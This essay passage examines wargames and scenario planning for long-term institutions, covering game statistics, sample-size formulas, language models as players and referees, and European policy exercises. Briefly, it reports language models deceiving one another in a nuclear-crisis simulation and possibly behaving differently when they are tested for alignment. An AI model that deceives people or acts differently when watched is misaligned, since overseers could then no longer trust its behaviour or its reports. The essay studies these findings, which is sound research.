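Players knew that the fifth round was the last. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out of the analysis, nuclear use in the control version fell from about 73 to 61 per cent, so in roughly one in eight of those games, players used nuclear weapons only in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. The estimated effect of tailored weapons rose from 2 to 24 per cent, though this could still have been due to chance. The players' knowledge of when the game would end, which has nothing to do with the research question, may therefore have obscured part of the effect.

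The designers made a nuclear attack cost about as much as any other attack and added no penalty for it, because they wanted players to develop their own rules about nuclear use. That is a reasonable choice for comparing two versions of the game, but it also affects how often players use nuclear weapons in both, so the results don't show that three in four real confrontations between nuclear powers would go nuclear. Ten times as many games would shrink the margin of error around the 73 per cent from about four points to just over one, but the figure would still come from a game in which a nuclear weapon costs little more than an ordinary missile.

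### Realism or numbers

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, make a general case for using games in research, particularly on rare events that leave little evidence. Their case rests on "ecological validity", the degree to which people behave in a test as they would in reality. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, lists their four reasons: games absorb people more than surveys do, organisers can recruit players who resemble real decision-makers, the players interact, and they face the consequences of their choices.

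SIGNAL keeps the interaction and the consequences, but its designers say it lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the contact with policymakers that a seminar game offers. Some of its players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had relevant expertise. That is reassuring, but a background in national security is very different from experience as president. Kurita (栗田), reviewing the debate in Japanese, reports that traditional wargamers have criticised experimental games and that the dispute is mainly about immersion, the choice of players and the value of repetition.

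Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott thinks the method can do more. If repeated games show that some feature makes people more likely to escalate, she argues, they should improve at least probabilistic predictions of when people will escalate. She has a point about predicting the direction of a change, but an experiment might support the claim that public flight records reduce cheating without helping to predict who will govern the climate in 2070. She also doubts that players think as leaders would when millions of lives are at stake, and random assignment doesn't solve that problem.

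### What a clear answer costs

Suppose a coalition forms in 30 per cent of runs, and the designers want to know whether a new rule would raise this to 60 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise that large (the study's "power"), and they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the rule makes no difference. A standard formula gives the number of runs they need in each version:

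n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.6 and *p* is their average, 0.45. The numerator is 3.77 and the denominator is 0.09, so the designers need 42 runs of each version. That makes 84 runs in total, or 840 players if each run needs ten.

| Coalition rate rises from 30% to | Runs of each version | Runs in total | Players, at ten a game |
|---|---|---|---|
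| 80% | 15 | 30 | 300 |
| 60% | 42 | 84 | 840 |
| 45% | 163 | 326 | 3,260 |
| 40% | 356 | 712 | 7,120 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Three facilitators took nearly four years to run Intelligence Rising 43 times. At that pace, 84 runs would take more than seven years, and they would be enough to detect only a large effect. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's *Hacking Nuclear Stability* recruited 580 players for a game about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. At ten players a game, that would be enough for 29 runs of each version.

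Putting a game online helps, but players still have to turn up at the same time. When a reviewer tried SIGNAL for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Video game review* (2019), nobody else was playing. The organisers had set hours when they hoped people would be online, but these were all during the working day.

Designers can manage with fewer players if they measure something more informative than whether a coalition formed. The number of moves it lasted, for example, distinguishes a pact that collapsed at once from one that nearly survived. Smaller games also require fewer players, but cutting ten parties to three changes which coalitions are possible.

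### Language models as players

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can play a party in the game by reading a briefing and writing out what that party does. Organizers then don't have to recruit players or work around their schedules. With models in all ten seats, the 840-player experiment might take an afternoon. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that AI can make games cheaper and create more opportunities for rigorous analysis.

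Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors include human players in their definition of a wargame, so by their standard this would be a computer simulation. It is an unusual one because a model can propose actions that no programmer listed. Researchers have tried many combinations of people, models and rules. A 2025 review of 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames sorts them partly by how much creative freedom the players and adjudicators have.

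One of the better-known systems is Snow Globe. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built it and has tested it with the CIA. It can advise human players, play allies or enemies, invent events, judge results or run whole games by itself. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people responded to a geopolitical crisis with help from AI assistants. They could choose assistants such as a "Pacifist", an "Aggressor" and a "Strategist".

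The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Presumably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The game tested how well people work with an assistant, so it provides little evidence about whether a fully automated run resembles a human one.

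Brennan and colleagues' observations while preparing the game are more relevant. Mistral 7B, a small model they used in testing, frequently steered towards diplomatic negotiation even when this didn't fit the character they had given it. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. They had also written personal assistants for individual players and were surprised by how similarly these behaved. Someone who ran a thousand games with Mistral 7B might therefore have mistaken the model's bias towards negotiation for evidence that great powers nearly always prefer to talk.

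An early comparison with human players, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), suggested the opposite bias. National security experts and language models played the same crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence about them than about language models in general.

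Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and an accident occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

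Payne found that the models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. They crossed the nuclear threshold readily, although full strategic attacks were rare. None chose to give way or withdraw. If the 21 runs were independent, the formula for outcomes that never appear would put the rate of giving way at no more than 13 per cent. But three models filled all 42 seats, so there were far fewer than 21 independent observations.

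The most striking result is that GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 per cent of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite, winning 100 per cent without a deadline and 33 per cent with one. Payne's totals imply that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference and the games were independent, the chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games would be about 3 per cent. But whether a game had a deadline depended on which crisis was played, so the two kinds of game also had different stories, and Claude was the opponent in three of the four open-ended games. An organiser could easily settle whether the deadline mattered by playing one crisis many times against one opponent, with and without the deadline.

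If the effect is real, a designer who tested only one kind of game would have misjudged both models. The newer models look less uniform than Mistral 7B did. The study doesn't show whether they are still more aggressive than experts, because no people played. Payne thinks AI simulation is useful only if researchers check it against known patterns of human reasoning.

### Language models as adjudicators

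People who want thousands of free-form runs usually use models both to play and to rule on the moves, because a human control team that had to rule on every move would limit the number of runs.

The US Army War College takes a cautious approach, described in its journal War Room (2026). After student teams brief their plans, the faculty discuss the main results among themselves. They then give a language model the plans, the scenario book, each team's private instructions and limits they have set, and the model writes a summary for the next turn. This probably saves a lot of writing, but the faculty still have to meet every turn, so it doesn't make large numbers of runs possible.

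Giving the model full control creates other problems. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), one language model ran a tabletop role-playing game and another checked whether players' actions were legitimate. Most players said the first model kept the story coherent, but most also said that it often misunderstood what they were trying to do and that their choices had only a slight effect. *CriticaLLM* attributes this to a conflict between keeping to the original plot and adapting it to the players. Stronger models than the fairly small ones used may understand players better, but any referee faces the same conflict. In a long-range game, a referee that protects the plot will keep steering towards the future the designer wrote down, so every run will seem to confirm that future.

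*Thumb on the scale* (2026) replaced human players with fixed scripts and used AI as the referee. Its author runs a company that designs wargames and could profit from the methods the paper discusses, but the idea is good. If the referee receives the same actions a hundred times, any variation in the rulings comes from the referee. Organisers could measure this variation before the first real run and ask experienced human referees to rule on a sample of the same moves. However, a script can't test how the referee handles moves nobody expected, and handling those is the main reason to use a free-form referee.

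In a simulation of the AI race published in May 2026, AI models fill nearly every role. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek play the companies that made them, competing for computing power, money and influence under the American and Chinese governments. Each turn represents a year. Panels made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini check the companies' actions, score their behaviour and adjust the two governments' values.

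Three of the four players therefore have a related model on the panel. If related models tend to rate the same behaviour as responsible, the panel may reward the player for reasons that a human judge would reject. The choice of judges also affected accuracy, because earlier models on the panels made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing resource limits, a problem largely fixed in newer ones.

The developers ran the simulation dozens of times, but each run lasted only three turns, and they say they can't make claims about long-term equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour the companies would settle into. They are right, and more runs of the same length wouldn't change that. The rules also let each value move by at most five points a turn on a 100-point scale, so no value could shift by more than 15 points in a run. The developers suggest runs of 10 to 50 turns, which could at least show whether a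 pattern lasts, though a small bias in the panel's rulings would have more turns to accumulate.

The weights in the scoring formula also affected the models' strategies, much as victory conditions affect human players. The models were more honest and showed more restraint when the formula gave more weight to the panel's opinion of their behaviour.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand observations

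Repeated runs with one language model can show how that model tends to play, but they are weak evidence of how other players would behave. The model's training is identical every time, and usually the briefing and the adjudicator are too. Payne cites an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, in which each company's models had a recognisable style. Google's were ruthless, for example, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this was disastrous for them.

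Statisticians estimate how much information related observations contain with this formula:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of runs and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, which would be 0 if they had nothing in common and 1 if they always ended alike. With a modest correlation of 0.05 (an invented figure), 1,000 runs give about as much evidence as 20 independent ones, and increasing the number to 10,000 adds almost nothing.

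Spreading the runs over different models is a much better use of the money. At the same correlation, a hundred runs with each of ten models would provide as much evidence as about 168 independent runs if the models had nothing in common. But the models are trained on much of the same text, so the actual figure is lower.

The shared bias matters less when an organiser only wants to compare two versions of a game. If a model chooses diplomacy too often in both, the measured difference between them may still be accurate. But this requires the model to respond to the changed feature roughly as people would. If it negotiates in every run, for example, public flight records will look useless because there was no cheating for them to prevent.

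Repeated runs also share the same wording. If a briefing is written so that China "demands" a pause rather than "proposes" one, the effect of that word will be present in all of a thousand runs. Organisers can address this by writing the same briefing in, say, twenty ways and assigning these at random too. If the results vary more between phrasings than between the two versions of the game, the organisers have mostly measured the effect of their wording. Models may also behave differently when researchers are testing them, which is the claim in the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). A game about catastrophic risks could easily look like such a test.

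It would help to know whether models can reproduce real decisions, as Green's role-players often did. Green's eight conflicts may not be a fair test, because a model's training data may include their outcomes. Brennan and colleagues mention that Snow Globe can draw scenarios from a collection of 496 historical crises, but the training data may include those outcomes too. A fair test would need disputes that ended after the model's training cutoff, and the organisers would have to seal the model's answers before the outcome was known.

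Until someone has done this on a large scale, automated runs are probably most useful for preparing human ones. An organiser could try fifty versions of a treaty overnight, discard those that collapse because of a badly chosen number, and have people play only the two or three that look promising. Any differences between how the people and the models behave would also be useful to know.

Bartels describes a RAND project that worked in this order before language models were available. The team had designed a mathematical model of how a conflict in space might escalate and planned to run thousands of cases. Before programming it, they had experts play a short game by hand. The players became more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage, as the team had predicted. But they also took some actions only to send the other side a message, and the model didn't include such actions. The team added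 them after the game; otherwise they would have been missing from all of the thousands of cases.

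## How do games feed into scenario planning for long-term institutions?

Scenario planners usually write their futures without any players. For example, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. These leave out anything the British government might do, which is sensible because officials are meant to test its policies against them. But somebody then has to work out how other governments and companies would respond to a policy, and players can help with that.

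Planners consider several futures because they can't forecast which one will happen. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* makes this case for AI, finding that neither expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. The argument is at least as strong for an institution that has to last until 2070.

### From the last move to a decision

In the invented example, the research institute has finished its pathway game about solar geoengineering. The United States and China ignored India's proposal for joint measurements in 2030, then accepted it in the replay. The institute wants to use the day's talk, orders and rulings to decide what kind of Authority to recommend.

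Planners first need a record of what each party in the game chose and why. For example, if China ignored a proposal because it distrusted Indian data, a neutral laboratory might help, but the laboratory would be useless if China hoped to keep a technical lead. Written orders show the choice but rarely the reason, and even a full transcript misses what players thought but didn't say.

The institute then looks for turning points, meaning decisions that would probably have changed the rest of the run had they gone the other way. *Policy Exercises* (Toth, 1988) recommends a debriefing that starts with specific events and gradually moves to the places where the story could have branched. Players are likely to name the dramatic moments, so the record omits decisions that nobody noticed making, such as leaving measurement to national agencies, even though these may have mattered more. Most turning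 points are also guesses because nobody saw the other branch, and the replayed first move shows only how one alternative begins.

The institute uses the turning points to write a new scenario or revise an old one. Toth calls the result a "future history", an account that looks back from the end of the period as a historian would. It draws on the original scenarios, the players' moves, the control team's rulings and the debriefing comments. The participants check a draft, and analysts then test it for consistency and compare it with other projections.

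A well-written history makes events look inevitable. Readers cannot tell a drought that the control team invented from a treaty that the players negotiated. The writers could prevent this by noting the origin of each event in the margin.

Consistency checks can also remove too much. In *The future(s) of global governance*, Saz-Carranza, Rueda-Sabater and colleagues (2024) wrote four scenarios for 2035 without using a game. They wanted the scenarios to be plausible, clearly different from each other, internally consistent, useful for decisions and challenging to conventional thinking. They discarded combinations that seemed incompatible, such as a split between the superpowers alongside fluid relations between governments. That is reasonable when no game has produced the combination, but if players have produced it, the planner should find out how before discarding it.

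Next, the institute tests its options in each scenario. The options might be an Authority with majority voting, an Authority with vetoes, and a loose club. The institute has to reduce each option's performance to a paragraph or a score. An average score of 5 can hide that one country does very well while another faces ruin, and the country facing ruin may leave.

Finally, the institute sets **signposts**, observable events that would suggest the world is moving towards one scenario rather than another. For example, if the two national programmes start publishing data in incompatible formats, the run without an Authority becomes more relevant. A signpost is only useful if somebody is watching for it and knows which decision to reopen when it appears. Over the years, officials change jobs and people forget why the list was written. A scheduled review helps, particularly if it includes new players.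 Toth thought the strength of his method would become clearer when organisers repeated an exercise with partly different groups, new scenarios and new data.

Few organisations have published a record of the whole route. Three European projects have described large parts of it.

### The Scenario Exploration System

More than 40 people worked in 2013 and 2014 on a study of eco-industries for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The centre published the study, but it was unlikely to have any further use. Bontoux, Sweeney and colleagues explain in *A Game for all Seasons* that the team then turned to a board game so that people who had not written the study's scenarios could work with them.

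The Joint Research Centre's *Scenario Exploration System* gives the rules for an edition about migration. Four players usually represent two policymakers, a business and a civil society organisation, and each writes down a long-term objective. In each of three rounds, a facilitator narrates the next part of the scenario. Each player then takes an action and backs it with tokens, which must last all three rounds. A fifth player, the Public Voice, rates the actions by awarding tokens of its own. Everyone then starts again in a contrasting scenario, with the same role and objective but different resources. The session takes about three hours.

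Here the scenarios are written before anyone plays. Players can test whether a plan works in two different futures, but they can do little to change either one. Bontoux and colleagues say the system is for exploring scenarios, not building them. When a player runs into the limits of the story, the moderator has to find a creative way around them. A scenario planner would want to know when this happens, because it may point to a future that the writers missed.

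The scoring also favours cooperation. A player's score for their own action is the total number of tokens behind it multiplied by the number the Public Voice awards. Suppose one player puts 2 tokens on their action, a partner adds 3, and the Public Voice awards 2. The action's owner scores (2 + 3) × 2 = 10 and the partner scores 3 × 2 = 6. If they had put the same tokens on separate actions and received the same ratings, the partner would still have scored 6, but the owner would have scored only 4. This suits a game meant to start constructive conversations, but it makes cooperation between players weak evidence that real ministries and companies would cooperate.

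The most interesting use for institutional design was in Bologna and Frankfurt, which both had plans for a local climate fund. Their administrations wondered whether they or business should take the lead. Each city had only one vision of its future, so the organisers created two routes to it, one led by the market and one by policy, and gave the players different resources on each. Bontoux and colleagues report "very powerful learnings" about how the two arrangements changed what each party could do, but they do not report that the exercise settled who should run either fund.

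The Commission's department for health and food safety used a food edition of the game in a one-day workshop with its actual stakeholders. The department was considering how its policy should develop after 15 years of strong emphasis on regulation, and the workshop contributed to an internal strategic reflection. Again, Bontoux and colleagues identify no policy that changed as a result.

The team does have feedback from more than 150 people who tested the original edition. On average, they rated it 7 to 8 out of 10 for helping them think strategically and about the long term. In later surveys, about three-quarters of respondents typically said they enjoyed the session and found it useful for learning from each other. Otherwise, the team judged success largely by whether the projects that had requested the game kept using it. Repeat use shows that clients liked the sessions, but it doesn't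 show whether the sessions changed anything, because people also return to workshops simply because they enjoy them.

One event in Reykjavik came closer to a test. Groups at four tables discussed what to do with waste fishing nets, using the same roles, objectives and scenarios, and reached largely consistent conclusions. Bontoux and colleagues rightly call this result preliminary. The groups had the same materials and probably much of the same professional knowledge, so their agreement would not be surprising even if the game had contributed little.

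The standard written record also leaves out the negotiations. Players write down their roles and actions, and the Public Voice notes the reasons for its ratings. Bontoux and colleagues recommend a dedicated note-taker, who can also ask players what they meant.

### Policy exercises at IIASA

In the 1980s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) was studying how economic development and the natural environment would affect each other over 30 to 100 years. Toth developed the **policy exercise** there to bring scientists and policymakers together on such questions. It has three phases: several months of preparation, a workshop of two to five days, and an evaluation that produces the future histories.

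Toth's organisers interview each policymaker for two to three hours before the workshop, partly to learn what that person would want to know about the future. They send out the manual in instalments because busy people don't read thick ones. At the workshop, teams of policymakers submit their policies to a control team of experts, which works out the consequences. Meanwhile, the policymakers assess the same policies themselves, and the two groups compare their answers. The comparison is a good check on adjudication. Where the answers differ, what happens next in the scenario depends on whose judgement the organisers accept.

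Toth describes six ways to present a scenario.

| Type | What the players receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflicting expert forecasts for the whole period | Set policy in stages while the control team updates the forecasts |
| 2 | Past data and the present situation, with no forecasts | Set policy in stages, with some surprises hidden in the data |
| 3 | A history in which reasonable decisions led to a crisis | Manage the crisis as the next generation of policymakers |
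| 4 | The state of the world late in the period, with no history | Write the history, mark its turning points and devise alternatives |
| 5 | A complete history of the period | Rewrite it several times with different policies |
| 6 | A continuation of present trends, often in a computer model | Intervene while the clock keeps running |

A Type 4 session is a useful supplement to an end-state game. Players in the invented 2070 game start with an Authority already in place, and the Type 4 session would ask them to explain how it got there. If every group needs a catastrophe to explain it, the designers learn that informed people find a peaceful route hard to imagine, though one may still exist.

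Toth's evidence is mostly about how to run an exercise. For instance, he learned from his first experiments not to skimp on preparation. In the debriefing, he asks participants how useful the exercise was and what they expect to change, and the organisers make their own assessment. For participants, he writes, the ultimate criterion is whether "the ordeal has been worth the time and effort". He gives no measurements of the exercises' effect on policy, and he stresses that their outcomes are not official decisions.

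### The Policy Operations Room in Helsinki

*A simulation exercise for incorporating long-term path dependencies in urgent decision-making* (Järvensivu, Räisänen and Hukkinen, 2021) describes a Finnish exercise with the players most organisers would like to have. The mayor of Helsinki, four deputy mayors, two party leaders from the city council and seven senior experts met in city hall. The mayor sent the invitations himself.

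The researchers wanted to show politicians how an urgent decision limits their successors' choices. The group began in 2022 and chose between promoting competition in energy and transport, tightening emissions limits, and investing in low-carbon technology. A short film then showed the consequences in 2030, when the group chose again from three options, completing one of nine possible routes. After another film, set in 2040, they discussed what had gone wrong and what the city should have done differently.

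The mayor got through a four-hour programme in two and a half hours. The debriefing took a little over 20 minutes, although the literature the researchers reviewed suggests that a debriefing can take up to half of an exercise. They later interviewed eight of the 14 participants and three city officials who had helped organise the session.

Participants found the global background convincing but the local choices less so, because the options seemed too narrow and cautious. The politicians said the game was too easy to play because they didn't have to worry about allies, the press or re-election. The researchers had expected them to bring their political conflicts into the game, but they discussed the options politely, like professional managers. The exercise could therefore test whether an institution would survive technical difficulties, but not political ones.

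One participant noticed that cutting emissions had left the city without the money or new ideas to cut them further. This is a useful concern for a city government, but the researchers had written the consequences of each option in advance, so the game provides no independent evidence that the danger is real.

The researchers got more reliable evidence from watching how the participants interacted. In ordinary Helsinki policymaking, experts present their information and leave before the politicians argue, but in the game they stayed. The politicians often called on the economic and energy experts, while the environmental experts said little. These experts were the people who would actually advise the city, so the pattern matters even to someone who finds the 2040 scenario implausible. It also suggests a small institutional change, such as requiring the chair to hear from every expert before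 a decision.

Järvensivu and colleagues call the exercise a significant motivator for change in the city, and interviewees thought Helsinki could benefit from assessing long-term consequences regularly. These are impressions from people interviewed within weeks of the exercise. The researchers don't report any later decision that it changed. They also can't repeat it, because the same politicians would already know the story and other participants wouldn't be the real decision-makers.

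To measure a game's effect, organisers could ask officials which option they favour before the game, after it and a year later, and compare their answers with those of officials who only read the scenarios. They could also check whether a clause or budget line in a later decision came from the session. None of the three projects reports such a measurement.

### A treaty, a review clause and a club

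Suppose planners are choosing between a fixed treaty, a treaty that members can revise every ten years, and an informal club. They score each option from 0 to 10 in three scenarios. They don't know how likely the scenarios are, so they look at **regret**, which is how far an option's score falls below the best score in the same scenario. They choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The numbers are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

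| | Stable relations | Shifting alliances | Fast-changing technology | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed treaty | 9 (0) | 3 (3) | 1 (3) | 3 |
| Treaty with review clause | 7 (2) | 5 (1) | 4 (0) | 2 |
| Informal club | 5 (4) | 6 (0) | 3 (1) | 4 |

The review clause wins. It is the best option in only one scenario, but it is never far behind.

The planners then hold a game. Several players form a coalition before the first review and use it to rewrite the voting rules in their favour. Nobody had thought of this, so the planners add a fourth scenario, in which the fixed treaty scores 6, the review clause 1 and the club 4. The regrets in that scenario are 0, 5 and 2. Across all four scenarios, the largest regret is now 3 for the fixed treaty, 5 for the review clause and 4 for the club, so the planners switch to the fixed treaty.

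One afternoon of play has reversed the recommendation, although the planners still don't know how likely such a coalition is. The rule doesn't take probability into account, so the recommendation would have changed even if the chance were one in a thousand. The game raised the possibility, but the planners need other evidence to judge how plausible it is. They could check whether the draft treaty would allow the manoeuvre, whether members of existing organisations have tried something similar, and whether players who know nothing of the first run find the same opening. Role play has succeeded in forecasting single decisions in present-day disputes, but that is little help with a review several decades away.

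They can also work out how likely the coalition would have to be. If the three original scenarios are equally likely, the review clause averages 5.33 across them and the fixed treaty 4.33, a lead of 1 point. In the fourth scenario the fixed treaty leads by 5. If that scenario has probability *q*, the fixed treaty has the higher expected score when

5*q* > 1 − *q*

which means when *q* is more than one in six. The planners don't need a precise forecast to use this. They only need to decide whether the coalition is more or less likely than that, which is a much easier question to put to experts.

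The choice also depends on the decision rule, since two sensible rules lead to different choices from the same table. A planner who wanted the highest worst score would have picked the review clause before the game, when its worst score was 4. After the game, the worst scores are 1, 1 and 3, so that planner would switch to the informal club.

Repairing the option may be better than switching. Suppose changes to voting rights needed the consent of nearly every member, while a simple majority could still update technical rules. If this version scored 7, 5, 3 and 4, its largest regret would be 2, less than the fixed treaty's. The game would then have been worth running because it led to a better clause, even if no such coalition ever forms.

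### Choices that are hard to reverse

The table assumes that members keep whatever they choose. If they could instead switch from the review clause to the fixed treaty when the coalition appeared, with a loss of 2 points, the review clause would score 4 in the fourth scenario. Its largest regret would fall back to 2, and it would again be the best choice. But the coalition would have to agree to give up the clause it was exploiting, and reversing other decisions may likewise require the consent of those who gain most from them.

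Voting rules are often easier to adopt than to reverse. If a body can amend its charter by majority vote, a majority can decide that future amendments require unanimity, and any single member can then block a return to majority voting. Similarly, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council must all ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that would remove their veto. When planners are unsure which rule is better, this is a reason to start with the one they can change later.

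The argument has limits. A powerful state may refuse to join without a veto, and an institution without that state may be worthless. Members also sometimes want a promise because it is hard to undo. For example, a small country that gives up its own geoengineering programme will want to know that next year's majority can't take away its vote.

A compromise is a veto that expires after, say, 15 years unless the members renew it, so that its holder needs the others' consent to keep it and can't block its end. A game could test this by giving the veto to one set of players and then passing it to another set, as in Toth's Type 3 scenarios. The first players might be generous in granting powers that their successors will inherit.

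A signpost is useful only if it appears before the choice becomes permanent. If members must decide on permanent vetoes in 2035 but a hostile coalition would become visible only at the first review in 2040, the planners need an earlier sign, such as members coordinating their proposals, or they need to postpone the decision.

### Testing a policy by writing a scenario

Planners can look for some of these problems without players. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone who proposes a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether every party has already taken the actions that serve it best.

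These questions reveal problems in many proposals. A call for "democratic, multinational" AI development may contain no plan. A plan to retrain workers may assume that AI, like past technologies, won't be able to do the new jobs too. "Beat China" leaves out what the winner would do next. A treaty may seem workable only because its author forgot that the signatories would look for ways to break it. A policy may also miss the main danger. The project argues, for example, that legal liability for AI companies would do little once the leading company has a rival only two months behind and can't tell whether its own best system is misaligned.

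The project's writers found an inconsistency in their own work this way. They wanted a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, but much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed what they thought governments should do now. The example is small, but more specific than most reports of what people learned from a scenario.

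A policy that passes the test isn't necessarily good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps a client reject bad bids but isn't enough to win the contract. The project also acknowledges that writers may grow too confident in a story because they have pictured it in detail, and it recommends writing several with different starting points. For example, liability fails in a scenario about a race that the project finds likely, but the project concedes that it might work well in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI.

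In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so planners shouldn't assume that leaders follow their country's interests. The reply was that asking what serves a country's interests is a way to check plans, not a description of how leaders behave. If a plan works only when a major party acts against its incentives, its author should say so and explain why that party would. That seems right, and it applies to the review clause. A planner who had asked what a majority could gain from the first review might have found the hostile coalition without running a game.

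Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without enforcement. A writer can have "the world" agree to a pause in one sentence, but in a game one player has to propose it and another has to sign, so a missing authority is harder to overlook. Similarly, the AI Futures Project values its tabletop exercise because each player pursues one party's interests and is likely to notice when a plan ignores them. It makes sense to write the scenario before playing it, so that a dozen people don't gather to find a gap that an hour of writing would have exposed.

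### Who decides what gets imagined?

The sponsors who pay for these exercises can influence which futures get considered. *The Use of Games in Strategic Foresight* (2021), a paper from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), argues that policymakers who routinely use foresight learn to manipulate it to support their existing aims and to fight for budgets. According to the paper, the organisers of Japanese wargames in the Second World War refloated sunken battleships and played again until Japan won. Replaying a game is good practice if the organisers report every run, but these organisers kept the results they liked.

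The team behind the DGAP paper also had a scenario removed from an exercise they designed for EU diplomats about governments that cooperate with criminals. Five of the scenarios concerned other countries, but in a sixth, the EU itself came to depend on criminal groups. The EU's Institute for Security Studies left out the sixth when it published the exercise because it considered the scenario needlessly provocative for the intended audience. The team calls this judgement understandable, and published the scenario themselves. But it was the only one in which the players' own institution was the problem, and an institution planning for its long-term future needs scenarios of that kind.

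A funder can influence scenarios before anyone writes them. Saz-Carranza and colleagues disclose that the funder of their work on global governance gave them one-word descriptions of the four scenarios it expected: regressive, disjointed, incremental and transformational. They kept these in mind but say the process was otherwise very open. Being given four labels makes a team likely to write four scenarios, and a future that is regressive for some countries and transformational for others doesn't fit neatly under any of these labels. However, the labels are broad, and a sponsor is entitled to ask for scenarios it can use.

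Players can limit a sponsor's control over a game, as defenders of games argue, but only if the rules let them do things the sponsor didn't script. Players of the Scenario Exploration System can't change the scenario much, and Helsinki's politicians had to choose from prepared options. City officials had helped the researchers keep those options realistic, and the politicians complained that the options were too timid. Järvensivu and colleagues concluded that researchers should use their position as outsiders to propose bolder ones.

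DGAP built its exercise to help diplomats discuss a taboo subject, but concluded that they needed no encouragement and might use the game as an excuse to go further than its designers intended. People take more risks when they play as one team, which helps them generate ideas but is less helpful when they are considering whether to work with criminals. An opposing team might restrain them, although DGAP warns that such teams can also reinforce prejudices about how outsiders behave.

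Disclosure is the easiest protection against sponsor influence. Organisers can publish the scenarios they dropped, say who asked them to drop each one and why, and report every run of the game. They can also have someone the sponsor did not choose write one of the scenarios, with the sponsor's own institution as the cause of the trouble.
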